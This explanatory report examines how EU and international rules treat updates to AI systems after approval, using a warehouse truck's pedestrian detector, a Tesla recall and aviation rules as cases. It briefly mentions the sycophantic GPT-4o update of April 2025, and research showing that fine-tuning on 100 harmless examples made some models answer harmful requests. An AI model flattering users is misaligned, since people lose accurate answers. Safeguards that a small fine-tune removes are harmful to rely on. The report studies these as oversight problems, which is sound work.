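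Systems on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

This spares companies from reassessing products that have not changed. But it also gives a provider a reason not to update an ageing model, since an update could trigger all the new duties. Leaving the model unchanged can be more dangerous than updating it, as it was for the truck after the warehouse added a night shift.

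#### When a customer makes the change

A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and must have it assessed. Fine-tuning can therefore make a company legally responsible for a model it did not build and may not understand. The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, a description of known limitations and ways the system fails, and the access needed for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

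### Modified general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission proposed that companies modifying somebody else's model should normally count as the provider of the modified model if their further training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

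The threshold is easy to apply but a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a company takes a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and fine-tunes the whole model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each. Going through them five times makes 250,000 tokens. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens for a model of a given size, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens, 20 million times as many. Yet Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to make some models answer most harmful requests.

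The test makes more sense for its main purpose, deciding who must document a model and its training. It would be wasteful to demand full documentation from everyone who fine-tunes a chatbot for customer service. A company that makes only a small modification can still have high-risk duties if it uses the model for something like recruitment, because those duties depend on the use. But a result below the threshold is not evidence that the modified model is safe.

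### Software updates for road vehicles

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for road vehicles in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. It took effect in January 2021 and covers all vehicle software, whether or not it uses machine learning. The manufacturer first needs a three-year certificate for its update process. Before each update, it must determine whether the new software affects any system that needed official approval, or adds or alters functions that were absent when the authority approved the vehicle. If the update affects an approval, the manufacturer must return to the authority. An identification number links the approved software to its approval.

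The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to restore the earlier version or reach a safe state if an update fails or stops halfway. This protects against a broken installation but not against a new model that installs correctly and detects fewer pedestrians than the old one.

The certificate for the update process does not approve future changes, so whether an update must be assessed again depends on how the manufacturer classifies it. A new radio menu is easy to classify. A retrained pedestrian detector clearly affects a safety-related system, but the manufacturer may not know what the retraining has changed until it has finished testing.

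#### A recall in which an update was the fault and the remedy

The United States has no such approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and correct safety defects afterwards through recalls. In October 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its "Full Self-Driving" beta to drivers who were testing it. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Some drivers soon reported false collision warnings and sudden braking.

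In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, Tesla traced the problem to a loss of communication between two chips in cars that had just woken from a standby mode. This made the neural networks that process video run less consistently and produce wrong speeds for other vehicles, so the car could brake when no collision was imminent. Tesla cancelled the update, temporarily disabled the affected functions and sent out a corrected version within days. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles, and by 29 October all but 17 had the correction. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries.

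The remedy was extremely fast because it could be sent through the same channel as the fault. But the fault had already reached thousands of cars on public roads. The fault was in how the chips communicated, so testing the networks with recorded video on a single computer would probably have missed it. A rule requiring reassessment only after retraining would also have missed it.

### Aviation and the general standards

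European aviation rules divide changes to an approved aircraft into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly. All other changes are major and need a fuller examination. This division works well for a new seat cover or a stronger wing bracket, but for a learned component, an engineer needs test results to show that a change has no appreciable effect.

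The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a concept paper, which is guidance and not law. The second issue, published in 2024, covers models that engineers train and freeze before use, but not models that learn in operation. Engineers can therefore treat a retrained model as a new version and assess it before it flies. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

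The general standards say less about legal approval and more about engineering work:

| Document | Status | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a specification | Treats safety work as continuing in use, with monitoring and renewed assessment when the system or its surroundings change |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 as a technical report | Describes methods and risks but imposes no requirements |
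| ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the same subject | Planned successor | Intended to turn the earlier advice into requirements |

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot show that an update complies with it. The manufacturer can use the report's methods to support a safety argument, but an assessor still has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

### Machinery with learned safety components

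The warehouse truck is a machine, so the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, will matter more to it than the rules for cars or aircraft. Under the regulation, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases an existing risk, and it needs certain new protective measures, such as a guard or protective device that requires changing the existing safety controls. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties.

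The regulation also requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour. A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to check products. A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and area of movement, and somebody must be able to correct the machine at any time.

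Until July 2026, machinery was also due to come directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus moved it from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, the full high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, while products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, get most of their AI requirements from their own sector's law. Article 43(4) therefore does not apply directly to the truck.

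The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus lists the AI Act provisions that these requirements must reflect, including the technical requirements and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The list includes Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for managing modifications, but not Article 43(4), which sets out when a conformity assessment must be repeated. The truck's manufacturer will therefore probably have to show that it controls changes, but it may not have to follow the AI Act's rule on repeating the assessment.

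The trade publication Gazete Makina calls the move a dangerous step backward for workers and says it confirms many of trade unions' fears. The European Union answers that the new requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Neither side can yet prove its case. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes, the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and there are no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation yet.

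### Three changes to the truck

The manufacturer first has to decide whether the detector is a safety component. Under the Omnibus, it is one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people.

The detector is a safety component if the risk assessment relies on it to slow the truck. The manufacturer might instead claim that slowing is only meant to prevent sudden stops that spill the load. In that case, the classification depends on whether a person the detector misses is in danger while the laser scanner still works, and the truck relies on the scanner more often when the detector misses more people. The classification may also differ between laws. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of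 May 2026 treat the AI Act's definition of a safety component as independent of the definitions in other product laws.

Suppose the detector is a safety component under both laws, and the truck goes on sale after January 2027. The middle column shows what the AI Act's test would require if it applied directly:

| Change | AI Act test | Machinery Regulation test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on pictures of new winter clothing | No new assessment if the manufacturer planned it and stayed within the documented limits | Not substantial if planned, or if it increases no risk |
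| A detector of a new design | A plan for retraining would probably not cover it, so the answer depends on whether it affects compliance | Not substantial if it increases no risk, however different the design |
| Learning in use | No new assessment while the detector stays within limits set beforehand | A notified body has to assess the component before sale, but it is unclear which later changes need another assessment |

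Both tests are partly circular when a retraining is unplanned. To decide whether it needs a new assessment, the manufacturer must know whether the risk has increased, and finding that out takes most of an assessment. Regulators could avoid this by treating every unplanned retraining as a substantial change. That would be simple, but it would discourage manufacturers from correcting faults.

The tests also give little guidance on changes that reduce one risk and increase another. The retrained detector in the earlier example missed fewer people overall but more who were crouching. The manufacturer could argue that the total risk had fallen, but a worker who picks goods from the bottom shelf would have a better argument that an existing risk had increased, because she is in more danger than before.

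Even then, the change may not count as substantial under the Machinery Regulation, because a substantial change must also make new protective measures necessary. If the manufacturer can deal with the misses by lowering the truck's speed, the change might not qualify, even though it made the detector worse at protecting her. The change would still need checking. If a notified body has certified the truck's type, the manufacturer must tell it about modifications that may affect conformity, whether or not they count as substantial.

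It is also uncertain how much the term "self-evolving" covers. It clearly covers a detector that adjusts itself during a shift. It might also cover one that learned its behaviour in the factory and was then fixed, because the regulation refers to machine learning and to partially self-evolving behaviour. If the term covers both, a notified body must assess the detector before any of the three changes. If it covers only the first, the notified body must do so only for learning in use, and the manufacturer may have a choice of procedure for the other two changes.

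A new night shift would not trigger reassessment under any of these tests. The machine and its purpose are the same, so nobody has modified it in the legal sense, even if the detector now misses three times as many people. Only a duty to monitor the truck after sale would reveal the problem, so it matters that the Omnibus puts monitoring on the list for machinery.

### The dispute over approval in advance

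Approving a change in advance assumes that someone can set limits on the change before making it. That assumption is reasonable for the truck's estimate of the floor's grip, but entanglement makes it much harder to set limits for a retrained detector.

Regulators answer that they do not need to predict the new weights. The FDA approves a plan that sets out the kinds of change, how they will be checked and the results they must achieve. A version that falls short cannot be released under that plan. A reviewer who examined each new version would not understand its weights either and would have to rely mostly on the same kinds of test. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews could delay improvements that would help patients.

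This answer is weak because the tests can only cover what their writers thought of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so its release tests could not detect that problem in the GPT-4o update. A reviewer who sees the new version can ask about last month's accidents or a complaint from one hospital, but a plan written three years earlier contains only the questions that seemed important then, unless somebody revises it.

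Small risks also accumulate under a plan. Suppose one retrained detector in five has a dangerous new weakness and the approved tests miss one such weakness in ten. Each attempted update then has a 2% chance of putting a dangerous version into use. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that this happens at least once is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If a fresh review caught half the weaknesses that the tests missed, the figure would fall to about 18%. But if each review took three months, the trucks would use an older detector during that time, and it may be missing more people every week. Case-by-case approval is safer only if the reviewers find enough additional weaknesses to make up for the delay.

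Approving changes in advance is easiest to justify when something other than the model limits the harm. Because the cold-store truck has a laser scanner, it needs only a loose limit on how often its detector misses a person. A regulator can reasonably approve that limit before the manufacturer trains the next version, provided that the tests also cover people the scanner cannot detect. A model that recommends doses of a blood thinner has no equivalent of the scanner, so a regulator would have better reason to approve only a few updates at a time, require minimum results for every important group of patients, and review the plan itself before allowing more.
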